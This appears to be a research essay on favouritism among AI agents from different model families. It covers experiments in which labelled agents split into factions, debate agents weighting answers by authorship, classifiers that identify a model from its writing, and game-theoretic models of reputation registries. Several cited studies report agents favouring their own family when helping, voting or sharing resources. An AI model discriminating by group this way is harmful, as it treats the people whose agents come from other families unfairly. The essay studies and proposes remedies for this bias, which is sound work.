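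A reputation registry that records each agent's conduct should help agents on the stronger models recognise a reliable stranger from another family, though agents on the smallest models would probably still judge by group. If the registry also listed each agent's family, its log of who helped whom would resemble Chen's scripted histories, and a log that showed families favouring themselves could lead Astra and Sonnet 5.5 to do the same. The registry could avoid this by leaving out each agent's family.

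If enforcement imposes a penalty *f* for refusing to help, helping is stable when *s* ≥ (*c* − *f*)/*b*. With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, a penalty of 0.5 lowers the threshold from one third to one sixth. A penalty of 1 lowers it to zero, so an agent no longer needs to guess whether its partner thinks alike. Enforcement can also signal what is acceptable. When members of an agent's own group had mistreated it, Chen found that a public reprimand from the rest of the group restored its attachment better than an apology or the return of the points. But on GPT-5.6 Terra, the reprimand also raised favouritism towards the group to 9.3 points, compared with 2.3 when nobody intervened. An enforcement body that belonged to one side could therefore strengthen the loyalty that a neutral body is meant to weaken. Chen did not test a reprimand from outside the groups.

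Interoperability standards do not directly address any of these causes, since an agent can favour its own family whatever protocol it uses. But they can remove differences in behaviour that look like favouritism or provoke it. Grok agents received little on the shared cluster partly because they seldom asked. If a protocol required every agent to state its needs in the same form, a responder would have a comparable request from each.

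## Does hiding an agent's origin stop the favouritism?

Hiding agents' origins stopped the favouritism in the most direct test so far. Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026), in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, found that groups of agents split by model family only when they could see one another's family. The models were small and the researchers invented the games, so the result may not hold for the strongest models, some of which can recognise a model from its writing. A French trial with job applicants showed that hiding an identity can also remove information that worked in someone's favour.

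### Two voting games

Del Giudice and colleagues built groups of 9, 12 or 25 agents from up to five families: Google's Gemma, OpenAI's GPT-OSS, Nvidia's Nemotron, Alibaba's Qwen and Zhipu's GLM. All five models have open weights and can run on a single machine with four graphics processors.

In the leader-election game, every agent votes in each round for one member to represent the group and sends a short message to two others. The group succeeds if one candidate wins at least three quarters of the votes within 20 rounds. In the exclusion game, the agents vote to remove members. Each removal requires about two thirds of the votes, and the group succeeds once it is as small as its smallest family was at the start. All the agents succeed or fail together, so none gains by supporting its own family or loses by being removed.

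The researchers ran each version 50 times and changed only what the agents could see. Without labels, an agent saw its peers as agent_0, agent_1 and so on. With labels, it also saw its own model family and theirs. In another version, they shuffled the labels, so a Qwen agent might be labelled Gemma. They then repeated the labelled and shuffled versions with colours, such as teal and coral, instead of family names.

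To measure whether a group had split, the team reconstructed who followed whom. If one agent votes for agent_5 and messages a peer, and the peer votes for agent_5 in the next round, the peer counts as following the sender. A standard algorithm then sorts the agents into clusters that follow one another more than they follow the rest, using no information about their families. The team compared these clusters with the labels using adjusted mutual information, which is about 0 when the two overlap no more than they would by chance and 1 when they match exactly. An experiment counted as a split only if it passed four statistical tests, two on this score and two on the ratio of agreement within labels to agreement between them.

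The agents split in all 24 experiments with true or shuffled family names and in none of the 12 without labels. The score was between 0.02 and 0.08 without labels. With true labels, it was between 0.24 and 0.53 in the leader game and between 0.55 and 0.76 in the exclusion game. Groups with equal numbers from each family split as strongly as groups in which one family was larger, so the agents were not simply joining a majority.

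When the names were shuffled, the clusters matched the visible labels more closely than the true families in every experiment. The models also had little information about their own family that could counter a false label. When asked which family they belonged to, they answered correctly 35 per cent of the time with no label in the prompt and 11 per cent of the time with a false one. Colours also split the groups. In exclusion games with nine agents, the split was at least as strong with colours as with family names, so it did not depend on anything the models had learned about Gemma or Qwen.

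### What the split costs

Averaged over the two games, labelled groups took 30 per cent more rounds than unlabelled groups and generated 55 per cent more tokens, the units in which models read and write text. Their success rate was 81 per cent, compared with 96 per cent for unlabelled groups. The success rates leave out the exclusion game with 25 agents, which was too hard to be informative. Unlabelled groups won 8 of 100 runs of that game and labelled groups won none.

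| Task | Agents | Success without labels | Success with true labels | Tokens with labels, relative to without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader election | 9 | 100% | 96% | 1.76 |
| Leader election | 12 | 99% | 86% | 1.82 |
| Leader election | 25 | 99% | 84% | 1.86 |
| Exclusion | 9 | 100% | 89% | 1.37 |
| Exclusion | 12 | 83% | 50% | 1.35 |
| Exclusion | 25 | 8% | 0% | 1.14 |
| Science questions | 9 | 82% | 75% | 1.10 |
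| Science questions | 12 | 72% | 64% | 1.09 |

The voting rules help to explain the delay. A group of nine with three agents from each family needs seven votes to elect a leader. Two families have only six, so the group cannot elect one until agents from all three back the same candidate. In the labelled leader games with 12 agents, about 60 per cent of messages named a model family, compared with none in the unlabelled games. One Qwen agent labelled as Gemma described the vote as "a race between the Qwen-led coalition and a unified GPT front".

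The last two rows of the table come from a version of the task with right and wrong answers. The agents discussed a question from GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, and elected a leader whose answer counted as the group's. They could judge one another by the quality of their answers, but labels still split the groups and success fell by about 7 or 8 percentage points. A run also counted as a failure if the group elected nobody, so the fall does not show that labelled groups reasoned worse, as some may only have run out of time.

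Hiding the labels made the groups in these games more successful as well as less divided, which is some evidence against the worry that hiding origin might reduce helping altogether. But an agent gives up nothing by following another agent's vote, so the games do not test the case in which Hammond and Axelrod thought favouritism was needed, where helpers must give up a lot.

The games probably exaggerate the influence of labels in another way. In the first round of the leader game, a label is an agent's only reason to prefer agent_0 to agent_8, whereas a lender's agent would also see an applicant's income and repayment record. The researchers describe the games as having no stakes for any family, but the prompt for the leader game told the agents that the leader would be the group's only channel to humans and would pass on humans' orders. An agent could reasonably care which model held that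 position.

The unlabelled agents kept individual names throughout a game, but no factions formed around those names. Chen's agents went on favouring their own group after she hid its label, but they had already learned who belonged to it. Del Giudice's agents had never learned this. Hiding origin is therefore likely to work better from first contact than after agents have interacted with their origins visible.

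### Debates without authors

Researchers have also tried removing the author's identity from answers that agents discuss. In multi-agent debate, several agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own. *When Identity Skews Debate* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) studied groups of five agents running on the same model, with each agent seeing one peer's answer. The usual prompt presents one answer as the agent's own most recent opinion and the other as another agent's. The paper's anonymised prompt lists both as opinions from agents, in random order.

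When an agent and its peer had disagreed, Choi and colleagues counted how often the agent then adopted the peer's answer and how often it kept its own. They write the difference between these two rates as

Δ = [(*a*ₚ − *a*ₒ) + (*w*ₚ − *w*ₒ)] / *A*

Here *a*ₚ and *a*ₒ are the agent's prior confidence in the peer's answer and in its own, *w*ₚ and *w*ₒ are the extra weights it gives each answer because of who wrote it, and *A* is the sum of its confidence and weights. An agent that cannot tell which answer is its own has no basis for unequal weights, so the second bracket is zero. The first should average zero over many questions, because every agent runs on the same model and none is systematically more confident than its peer. Anonymising should therefore bring Δ close to zero, and the fall in Δ measures the bias due to authorship.

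On questions from a professional medical exam, agents running on Qwen2.5 32B adopted the peer's answer 80 per cent of the time and kept their own 19 per cent, so Δ was 0.608. With authorship hidden, the rates were 51 and 49 per cent and Δ was 0.024. Across five models and four sets of questions, authorship labels pushed agents towards the peer's answer in 18 of 20 combinations. Anonymising brought Δ closer to zero in 16 of the 20. In three of the other four, Δ was already below 0.04. In the fourth, Llama 3.1 8B went from favouring the peer's answer by 0.151 to favouring its own by 0.157, so Choi and colleagues' claim that anonymising eliminates the bias is a little too strong.

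Hiding authorship left accuracy largely unchanged. It made Qwen2.5 32B 64 per cent less likely to abandon a correct answer for a peer's wrong one, and 15 per cent less likely to abandon a wrong answer for a peer's correct one. In the study's mathematical model, anonymising should not systematically improve accuracy, since it gives the agents no new evidence about the question.

Hiding who wrote an answer could still do harm if some agents know more than others. Choi and colleagues tested this by giving Qwen2.5 7B agents different personas, including a doctor and a general assistant. Anonymising cut the rates at which agents adopted the doctor's and the assistant's answers by a third each. But both personas were roughly 80 per cent accurate, so the doctor had no extra expertise for anonymising to hide. The test would be more informative with a group in which one model was clearly better than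 the rest.

This study hid whether an answer was the agent's own or a peer's, not which company's model wrote it. The persona experiments by Lei and colleagues come closer to testing group membership. Removing both peers' personas from the prompt brought the preference for the similar peer closest to zero. Leaving the personas visible but instructing GPT-4o to judge the arguments only on their merits also reduced the preference substantially, and by more than asking it to argue the opposing case or consult imaginary advisers. An operator that cannot control what its agent sees could try such an instruction. It may be less reliable against favouritism by model family, since Claude usually gave other reasons when it favoured another Claude agent.

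### Recognising a model from its writing

An agent's messages may reveal its origin even when its name is hidden. Dietrich (2026) reports in *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* that hiding agents' identities in a system that rates political statements only partly removed the influence of identity on the agents' scores. The system uses models from several companies, and each model has its own habits of phrasing. GPT-5.2, for example, often describes a claim as "not verifiable as stated".

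Dietrich tested whether models could use such habits. He had Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Large analyse the same statements, removed the identifying information and asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B to choose each text's author from the four names. Claude chose correctly 70 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent by chance. It recognised 97 per cent of Gemini's texts and 79 per cent of its own, so it was doing more than recognising itself. Its accuracy rose to 99.6 per cent after it read 40 labelled examples. Llama performed at about chance level without examples, in a small sample, and reached only 39 per cent with them.

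The task was easier than most that an agent would face. Every model wrote about the same statements under the same instructions, and Claude knew that the author was one of four. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, used 799 varied, mostly open-ended requests and trained simple classifiers to tell apart models from eight families. The best of their standard classifiers was right 81 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent by chance. They then tried to disguise the texts:

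- Removing opening and closing words, formatting, capital letters and punctuation cut accuracy to 67 per cent.
- Having another model paraphrase the whole text cut it to 72 per cent.
- Doing both cut it to 56 per cent, which is still more than four times the rate expected by chance.

Short or tightly specified texts revealed much less. With 50 words of disguised text, accuracy was between 22 and 27 per cent. Even without disguise, accuracy was 36 per cent when the models rewrote a given text, compared with 95 per cent when they gave arguments or advice. An agent that fills in a loan form therefore reveals less about its origin than one that argues for a lower rate.

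*Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs*, a survey published in 2026, reports that model families are easy to tell apart from their output, but that the result depends on the prompt and the settings used to generate text. This gives some reason to think that a bank could partly conceal which model its agent runs on by instructing it to write in a house style. The classifiers that Modarres and colleagues trained also chose from a fixed list of models, whereas an agent in an open market may meet a model that no classifier was trained on.

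An agent that can ask questions has a further advantage in identifying another agent's origin. *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations* (2026) describes earlier work in which a tool called LLMmap identified 42 model versions with over 95 per cent accuracy from eight specially written exchanges. A negotiating agent could put similar questions to its counterpart during an ordinary conversation. Behaviour may also reveal an agent's origin. Grok agents asked for help far less often than others in Cassel's cluster setting, so a partner that knew of this habit might guess the family of an agent that never asked.

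### Whether agents use what they can recognise

An agent can recognise a family without favouring it. Del Giudice and colleagues measured how well each model predicted messages from its own family and from others. Models predicted their own family's text slightly better, by at most 0.07 nats per character (a nat is a logarithmic unit of probability). This difference appeared whether or not the agents could see labels, and it followed the true family when the labels were false. But the groups split only when labels were visible, and they split along those labels. The researchers reasonably conclude that writing style cannot explain the splits.

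That conclusion is weaker evidence that hiding a name is enough. A difference of 0.07 nats per character could add up to 14 nats over a 200-character message, although ordinary variation between messages may be larger than that. Most of the models also could not name their own family, so they had little chance of connecting a familiar style with a group they belonged to. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognised most of its own texts when Dietrich asked it to, but neither study shows whether a model with that ability would look for family members without being prompted.

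Even without labels, GPT-OSS agents in the leader game gave votes cast by their own family a somewhat higher probability than other votes. The gap more than doubled when they could see labels. The gap without labels might arise because agents respond to a familiar style, or because copies of one model independently choose the same candidate. The cause matters for design because hiding origin more thoroughly would not stop copies from reasoning alike.

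In Cassel's procurement setting, when a recipient had a false name, its actual model made no significant difference to what Claude Opus 4.8 shared. But Claude always saw a name, which may have outweighed subtler cues. A better test would remove the names and check whether Claude recipients still received more, both with ordinary messages and with messages paraphrased by another model. If paraphrasing reduced the difference, writing style would be the likely cause.

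### What an uncertain guess is worth

Suppose a developer's models run 10 per cent of the agents in a market, and another agent uses a classifier to detect that developer's style. The classifier flags 80 per cent of the developer's agents and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others. Among 1,000 agents, it flags 80 of the developer's 100 and 45 of the other 900. A flagged agent therefore has a 64 per cent chance (80/125) of being one of the developer's.

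A guess of this quality could preserve much of the original favouritism. Suppose an agent gives extra help to members of its own family and, when unsure, scales that help to the probability that its partner is one. A flagged partner gets 64 per cent of the full amount, and an unflagged partner gets about 2 per cent, because 20 of the 875 unflagged agents belong to the family. On average, family members then receive about 52 per cent of the extra help and other agents about 5 per cent, which leaves a little under half of the original gap. The gap would disappear if the agent gave extra help only when it was at least 90 per cent sure.

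How often a flag is right depends as much on the developer's market share as on the classifier. With 40 per cent of the market, the same classifier flags 320 of the developer's agents and 30 others, so a flag is right 91 per cent of the time. With 2 per cent, a flag is right only about a quarter of the time. Concealment therefore protects small developers' agents from correct identification better than it protects large developers' agents. But it also exposes some agents to mistaken treatment. In the original example, 45 agents from other developers would receive help or hostility meant for the developer's agents.

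Repeated contact makes the guess more certain. If a second message produced an independent flag, the probability that the guess is right would rise from 64 to about 97 per cent. The errors are unlikely to be independent, because an agent whose operator prefers a Claude-like style would trigger the same false alarm each time. Still, a persistent identifier that helps partners remember an agent's conduct also lets them compare its messages, which makes its origin easier to infer.

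Designers can limit how much an agent's writing reveals its origin by restricting what other agents see of it. Standard forms for prices, quantities and deadlines leave little room for style. Where agents need to exchange free text, neutral software could paraphrase it first. This would probably hide the origin of long messages only partly, since a classifier in Modarres's tests still identified the model family behind 56 per cent of full-length responses after paraphrasing and the removal of surface cues. Paraphrasing could also change the meaning of an offer, so it seems better suited to a review panel discussing a report's quality than to agents agreeing the wording of a contract.

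### When hiding a name does harm

Employers have tried a similar remedy, and it backfired in one randomised trial. *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon, 2015) reports on a programme in which the French public employment service removed names and other personal details from job applications. Firms could choose whether to take part, and the researchers randomly assigned those that did to receive either anonymous or ordinary applications. Firms that received anonymous applications were less likely to interview and hire minority candidates than firms that received ordinary ones.

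The researchers give two explanations. Firms that were already favourable to minority candidates were more likely to volunteer, so there was less discrimination for anonymity to remove. Anonymity also prevented recruiters from making allowances. A recruiter who knows that a candidate belongs to a minority may judge a gap in employment or a weak qualification less harshly, perhaps because the candidate has had fewer opportunities, but can't do this when the name is hidden.

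The first explanation applies readily to AI agents. If a marketplace invites lenders to hide the origin of customers' agents, the lenders that accept may be those whose agents show little favouritism. A trial among them could find no benefit, or even some harm, and would reveal little about the lenders that refused. To learn about the lenders that refused, the marketplace would have to study them directly or randomly assign the rule among all lenders.

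The second carries over only where origin helps an agent to interpret something else. Suppose agents of one family rarely ask for help even when they need it. A partner that knew this could offer help unasked, and hiding the family would remove its reason to do so. Cassel's results give no sign that agents make such allowances, since most models gave least to the Grok agents, which seldom asked. Hiding origin would lose even less useful information in the loan example, because origin doesn't help to predict repayment.

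Knowing the origin is more useful in technical work. Reviewers who know that one family tends to invent references can check its references more carefully, while an agent that sees only an anonymous report may trust them too much. Attaching a warning about that weakness to the report, without naming the family, would preserve some of this benefit, as long as whoever assigns the review still knows the origin. But if every report from one family carried the same warning, reviewers could learn to recognise the family from it.

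The French result also shows why a trial of hidden origin should report outcomes for each family separately. Hiding origin could raise the average amount of help and narrow the average gap while leaving one family's agents, and the people they represent, worse off. An average over all agents would not reveal that loss.

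## Would shared reputations replace judgement by origin?

A shared record of past conduct could help an agent decide whether to deal with another agent whose origin it cannot see, and would be a better guide than origin when it can. Evolutionary models suggest that such a record can replace judgement by origin, provided that it rates agents individually, agents from every developer use it, and everyone who rates conduct applies the same rule. If each developer keeps its own record, the models predict favouritism even among agents that do not know one another's origin.

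### Who counts as good

Models of indirect reciprocity usually repeat the donation game among strangers. In each round, one agent (the donor) decides whether to help another (the recipient), at cost *c* and benefit *b* as before. An observer rates the donor good or bad, and later donors consult that rating. A discriminator is an agent that helps only recipients rated good. It bears the cost *c* whenever it helps, but agents it has never met help it because of its own good rating.

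The observer's rule determines which actions earn a good rating. *Adherence to public institutions that foster cooperation* (Radzvilavicius, Kessinger and Plotkin, 2021) compares the four most prominent rules. Under all four, a donor earns a good rating for helping a recipient with a good reputation and a bad rating for refusing to help. The rules differ in how they rate a donor's treatment of a recipient with a bad reputation.

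| Rule | Helps a good recipient | Refuses a good recipient | Helps a bad recipient | Refuses a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | Good | Bad |
| Simple standing | Good | Bad | Good | Good |
| Stern judging | Good | Bad | Bad | Good |
| Shunning | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad |

Image scoring rates donors only on what they did, so it penalises discriminators for refusing cheats. Let *g* be the share of discriminators with a good rating and *μ* the chance that the observer records the wrong rating. A discriminator meets a good recipient with probability *g*, helps, and earns a good rating unless the observer errs. It meets a bad one with probability 1 − *g*, refuses, and earns a good rating only if the observer errs. So *g* = *g*(1 − *μ*) + (1 − *g*)*μ*, which gives *g* = 1/2 for any *μ* above zero. Half of the discriminators end up with a bad rating despite doing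 nothing wrong. Shunning leads to the same equation.

Under both simple standing and stern judging, an agent can refuse to help a bad recipient without losing its good rating. A discriminator therefore loses that rating only through an error, and *g* = 1 − *μ*. *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* (Tateishi and Imada, 2026) recounts that theorists searched systematically for rules that sustain cooperation despite errors and found eight, all of which allow such refusals.

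A registry therefore needs more than a tally of help given and refused. A tally would lower a lender's score if its agent turned away a known forger. To apply either of the better rules, the registry would have to record what the rated agent did in each dealing and the partner's standing at the time.

### What happens when each group keeps its own record

*Groupwise information sharing promotes ingroup favoritism in indirect reciprocity* (Nakamura and Masuda, 2012) models a very large population divided into *M* equal groups. A donor's recipient comes from the donor's own group with probability *θ*. Each group has one observer, which rates every donor in the population and shares its ratings only within the group. All observers apply the same rule to everyone, and each independently records the wrong rating with a small probability *μ*. The donors are discriminators that use their own group's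 ratings and ignore which group a recipient belongs to.

Favouritism appears under both of the better rules, even though nothing in this set-up favours any agent. For *μ* = 0.01 and *θ* = 0.5, the table gives the percentage of agents with a good rating, which is also the percentage that donors help.

| Rule | Members of one's own group | Outsiders | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple standing | 1 − *μ* (99%) | about 1 − *μ*(1 + *θ*)/*θ* (97%) | about *μ*/*θ* (2 points) |
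| Stern judging | 1 − *μ* (99%) | 1/2 (50%) | 1/2 − *μ* (49 points) |

The gap arises because records that do not share information increasingly disagree. Suppose Claude agents consult one record and Gemini agents another, and both records follow stern judging. The Gemini record wrongly lists a courier's agent as bad, while the Claude record correctly lists it as good. A Claude agent that helps the courier's agent gets a good rating in the Claude record and a bad one in the Gemini record. Gemini agents then refuse to help the Claude agent and get bad ratings in the Claude record, so one mistake has led each record to rate agents from the other family as bad.

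Under stern judging, such disagreements multiply. Suppose each record is right about its own group and misjudges a share *d* of outsiders. Two records then disagree about a member of a third group with probability 2*d*(1 − *d*), and each disagreement gives another donor a wrong rating. Since 2*d*(1 − *d*) is larger than *d* whenever *d* is between zero and one half, disagreement grows until outside ratings are no better than chance. Simple standing limits this because helping always earns a good rating, so the Claude agent that helped the courier would have kept its good rating in every record.

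Whether discriminators do at least as well as agents with other strategies depends on how often groups mix. Under simple standing, they do if *b*/*c* lies between 1 and 1/(1 − *θ*). Above that limit, universal cooperators do better. A discriminator that refuses to help someone its own group's record wrongly lists as bad saves *c* but loses standing with other groups, whose help is worth more when groups mix often. Under stern judging with many groups, discriminators need *b*/*c* above 1/*θ*, or agents that never help will do better. Other groups' ratings of an agent are then unrelated to its conduct, so helping benefits the agent only through the help it gets from its own group.

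In a market where agents from four equally common model families meet at random, *θ* = 1/4. Simple standing is then stable only if help is worth less than about 1.3 times its cost. By Nakamura and Masuda's formula for four groups, stern judging is stable when help is worth more than 2.5 times its cost. If help is worth three times its cost, then of the two rules only stern judging is stable, and it leads agents to help their own family almost always and other families half the time.

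In this model, having fewer groups narrows the gap because fewer records can conflict, and a single shared record eliminates it. Hiding origin would not close the gap, because donors never look at origin. In Montrey and Shultz's simulations, by contrast, having only two groups made favouritism worse because players lumped all outsiders together.

Kawakatsu, Michel-Mata and colleagues (2024), in *When do stereotypes undermine indirect reciprocity?*, also found that favouritism appeared when members shared ratings only within their group, but not when everyone shared the same ratings or each individual kept its own. Private ratings are still a poor alternative, because individuals who rate others separately come to disagree so often that cooperation tends to collapse.

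### When a group excuses its own prejudice

A record open to everyone may still leave room for favouritism if groups also keep their own scores. Whitaker, Colombo and Rand (2018), in *Indirect Reciprocity and the Evolution of Prejudicial Groups*, simulated 100 agents, each with a universal reputation and a reputation within its own group, both between −5 and +5. Prejudiced agents discounted outsiders' universal reputations by a fraction *α*. The strategy of helping anyone whose reputation was at least as high as one's own came to dominate.

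Suppose an agent with a group reputation of 3 and *α* = 0.5 meets an outsider with a universal reputation of 4. The agent treats the outsider's reputation as 2 and refuses to help. Its group reputation doesn't fall, because its group also ranks the outsider lower. Its universal reputation falls unless it was already higher than the outsider's, but this hardly matters to an agent that deals mostly with its own group.

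In a model by Whitaker and colleagues, prejudice spread in a population that began with none, through random changes to one trait in a hundred. It stayed low when about nine in ten games were with outsiders, because agents then depended on their universal reputation. It was also lower when agents copied successful strategies from the whole population, not just their own group. Helpers in the model give up 70 per cent of what the recipient gains, and the researchers say that prejudice would be lower if helpers gave up less. They suggest that populations of simple autonomous machines could become prejudiced too.

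A common registry can discipline AI agents only if a poor rating there hurts their business. It will do little if a developer's agents earn most of their income from one another and keep an internal score that overlooks unfairness to outsiders.

### Scoring a family instead of an agent

A partner that knows only how a developer's agents behave on average may refuse good agents along with bad ones. Suppose 70 per cent of a developer's agents are honest in 95 per cent of their dealings, and the other 30 per cent are honest in only 10 per cent. Their average is 0.7 × 95 + 0.3 × 10 = 69.5 per cent. A partner that requires honesty in at least 70 per cent of dealings would refuse all of them if it scored them as a group, but would accept the more honest agents and refuse the rest if it scored each one individually.

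Group scoring also removes an operator's reason to improve a bad agent. If the developer has 1,000 agents and one operator makes a bad agent 95 per cent honest, the group's average rises by less than a tenth of a percentage point and the agent still gets no business. Six operators would have to make the change together to lift the average past 70 per cent, and the partner would then accept the remaining 294 bad agents as well.

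Individual records can quickly separate reliable agents from the others. A partner that has seen no record expects an agent from this developer to be honest 69.5 per cent of the time. One honest dealing raises that to about 91 per cent, and one dishonest dealing lowers it to about 20 per cent. If the partner requires at least four honest dealings out of five, it accepts about 98 per cent of the reliable agents and fewer than one in a thousand of the others. But a partner that judges new agents by the group's average will refuse them, so they will never build a record. The registry would need a way for them to start, such as small deals in which a partner risks little.

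Stewart and Raihani (2023), in *Group reciprocity and the evolution of stereotyping*, show how cooperation weakens as people judge larger groups by their average. In their model, a player helps a member of a group with probability *sk*/*n* + *r*. Here *k* of the *n* members the player deals with helped in the previous round, *r* is the player's baseline willingness to help, and *s* is how strongly it responds to the group. With *s* = 1 and *r* = 0, one member's refusal lowers everyone in the group's chance of help by 10 percentage points when *n* is 10 but by only 1 when *n* is 100, so the refuser bears less of the consequence in a larger group. In their approximation for larger groups, cooperative strategies' ability to resist invasion falls with the square of *n*.

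When help was worth 20 times its cost, players remained more likely than not to help members of groups of up to about 50. At five times the cost, the limit was about 10. A lender's agent that deals with thousands of agents from one model family would far exceed both limits. Attitudes to groups could also change suddenly. When Stewart and Raihani cut the benefit of help from five to two and a half times its cost, favourable attitudes turned unfavourable at intermediate costs of remembering individuals. In a credit market, a downturn that reduced the gains from lending might similarly turn a lender's agent against every customer whose agent ran on a given model.

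Those players had met the groups they judged, whereas Kawakatsu and colleagues studied judgements that reach players through ratings. They model two equal groups of discriminators that use stern judging. A discriminator consults the other player's group rating with probability *p*, and otherwise that player's individual rating. To rate a group, an observer judges one randomly chosen member and gives everyone in the group that rating. Each kind of rating may be public, shared within one group, or private to each individual.

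Group ratings sometimes reduced cooperation, but they increased it when agents shared them more widely than individual ratings, for example when everybody agreed about each group but rated individuals privately. The more widely shared kind of rating worked best because agreement mattered more than precision. Cooperation was usually highest when everyone relied only on that kind, since mixing the two created disagreement. Public individual ratings did as well as public group ratings as long as every agent was a discriminator.

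Individual and group ratings gave different results once other strategies entered the population. With *b* = 3, *c* = 1, an error rate of 2 per cent and all ratings public, discriminators that used individual ratings could hold out against agents that never helped. When they used group ratings in two thirds of decisions or more, the only stable outcome was that nobody helped anyone. An agent's own conduct then had almost no effect on how others treated it, which is the problem with the bad operator's agent described above.

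Group scoring can nevertheless take hold because looking up individuals reduces an agent's payoff. In Kawakatsu and colleagues' model, discriminators turned to group ratings when lookups reduced their payoff a lot, when errors were common, or when the benefit of help was little more than the payoff the helper gave up. Once a population relied on group ratings, the practice persisted until the payoff lost to a lookup fell to about 0.35, roughly a third of the payoff lost by helping. The share of decisions based on group ratings then dropped at once from about 85 per cent to zero.

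Lookups therefore need to be quick and easy from the start, before agents get into the habit of judging by family. A lender has time for one before it grants a loan, but an agent that could forward a file in a second may not spend another second checking who asked for it. Language models may need less encouragement than the players in these models, since the stronger ones Chen tested judged an individual by its own record when that conflicted with its group's.

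A group impression can also support cooperation if it summarises conduct. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Stereotyping by strategy standing diversifies cooperation patterns in indirect reciprocity*, studied a population with public individual ratings in which everyone follows the same strategy except rare newcomers. The newcomers sometimes stereotype, acting on the population's average rating instead of the recipient's own. The number of stable combinations of rating rule and cooperative strategy rose from 25 when newcomers never stereotyped to 60 when they always did. Eight of the new combinations achieved more than 90 per cent of the possible gain from cooperation, and weak stereotyping was enough to make them stable.

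In Wei and colleagues' model, only the newcomers stereotype, and the established population keeps using individual ratings. Stereotyping does not make cooperative strategies better at resisting agents that never help. This gives some support for using a family's average record when an agent has no history, but not for replacing individual records with it.

### One rule for everyone who rates

Language models that rated other agents might not all apply the same rule. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) gave 21 models released up to early 2025 43,200 short cases in which one person helped or refused another, and asked whether the first deserved a good or bad reputation. Nearly all the models approved of helping a good person and disapproved of refusing one, but they disagreed about how to judge someone who helped or refused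 a bad person. Most fell between image scoring and simple standing, while Llama 3.3 70B was close to stern judging and Grok 2 followed no consistent rule. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet applied very different rules, so even records kept by agents of one family might not be comparable.

The team then simulated populations whose observers used these rules, with an error rate of 1 per cent and help that gave the recipient five times what the helper gave up. When everyone shared the same ratings, cooperation averaged about 96 per cent under stern judging, 75 per cent under simple standing, 51 per cent under image scoring and 24 per cent under shunning. When individuals kept private ratings, cooperation fell almost to zero under Llama 3.3 70B's rule, while Claude 3.5 Haiku's rule, which was close to image scoring, still supported a moderate amount. Stern judging is thus the best rule for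 a complete common registry but among the worst when information is fragmented. Simple standing looks like the safer choice for a registry that some developers may not join, because it also produced the small gap in Nakamura and Masuda's model.

An operator could tell its agent which rule to apply, but Pires and colleagues found that instructions did not work equally well on all models. Telling models to aim for maximum cooperation moved every model tested towards image scoring, although image scoring performs worse than simple standing when ratings are public. A registry could instead ask agents to report only what happened, then compute the ratings itself. This would also address biases in how models judge, since nearly all of the 21 models' ratings varied with the gender and apparent cultural background of the people in the cases, which the models could infer from names.

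People introduce group bias at this stage too. Tateishi and Imada sorted 604 people in Japan into two groups by which of two painters they preferred, then asked them to rate donors from 0 to 100. Participants rated donors about 16 points lower for refusing a good recipient than for refusing a bad one, so they did take the recipient's standing into account. But they also rated the same conduct about 4 points higher when donor and recipient both belonged to their own group than when both belonged to the other group. Human moderators alone would not make a registry neutral.

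If developers chose their own rules, competition between them might not lead to the fairest one. Nakamura and Masuda simulated 8 or 20 groups, some using simple standing and others stern judging, with 60 per cent of dealings inside groups. Each additional stern group lowered cooperation and increased favouritism among all the groups. Yet when help was worth only twice what the helper gave up, stern groups always earned more than the others, so their rule would spread. When help was worth six times what the helper gave up, the outcome depended on which rule was more common at the start. *Indirect Reciprocity with Environmental Feedback* (2026) likewise finds that poor conditions favour rules that hold a group together well, while good conditions favour rules that do better in encounters between groups.

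A single rule would also have to cover deals with more than two parties. As *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026) points out, an agent in such a deal may face some partners in good standing and some in bad. Image scoring ignores the partners' standing, so it would approve of an agent that joins a consortium with one known cheat in it and penalise an agent that refuses to join. The other three rules in the table give no complete answer. Simple standing, for example, excuses refusing the cheat but not refusing the honest members, and an agent that stays out refuses both.

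### Why an agent would follow someone else's rating

An agent might prefer its own opinion to a registry's. Radzvilavicius and colleagues studied when individuals would give up their own judgement, modelling a public institution as a panel of *Q* observers that broadcasts one rating for each individual. A strict panel rates someone good only if every member agrees, while a tolerant panel needs only one member to agree. The researchers placed one follower of the panel among 49 discriminators that used their own ratings, let players copy those who earned more, and ran the simulation 2,500 times. Help gave the recipient five times what the helper lost, and the error rate was 2 per cent.

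Followers often took over the population. They made fewer refusals that others considered unjustified, so they lost less help in return. The kind of panel that spread depended on the rule:

- Under stern judging, a strict panel was far more likely to spread than a tolerant one. The first follower of a tolerant panel saw almost everyone as good and helped them all, but those who still relied on their own ratings gave it a bad rating about half the time.
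- Under image scoring, a tolerant panel of at least two spread easily, while a single observer gave followers no advantage.
- Under simple standing, large panels spread unless they were extremely strict, as long as individuals did not already consider matters from the donor's point of view.
- Under shunning, a tolerant panel spread only where individuals did consider the donor's point of view.

Once everyone followed the panel, no agent had a reason to stop, because a lone dissenter sometimes refused to cooperate with an agent that the panel rated good and then received a bad rating. The panel that produced the most cooperation always had more than one member, and two were usually enough. With an appropriate panel, even image scoring and shunning supported high cooperation, because a tolerant panel stopped one bad rating from leading to a chain of others.

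The size of the panel affects which mistakes reach the record. If two observers watch the same act and each errs 2 per cent of the time, a strict panel wrongly marks good conduct as bad about 4 per cent of the time, compared with 0.04 per cent for a tolerant panel. The strict panel wrongly marks bad conduct as good only 0.04 per cent of the time, compared with about 4 per cent for the tolerant panel. This calculation assumes that the observers err independently, which is more likely if they run on different model families.

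These results concern an institution that already exists, and Radzvilavicius and colleagues do not explain who founds it or persuades rivals to contribute. In their model, an agent gains by following the panel because others judge it by the same or similar ratings. A developer with a large market share might see less reason to join than a small one, since its agents can already share ratings with many of the partners they meet.

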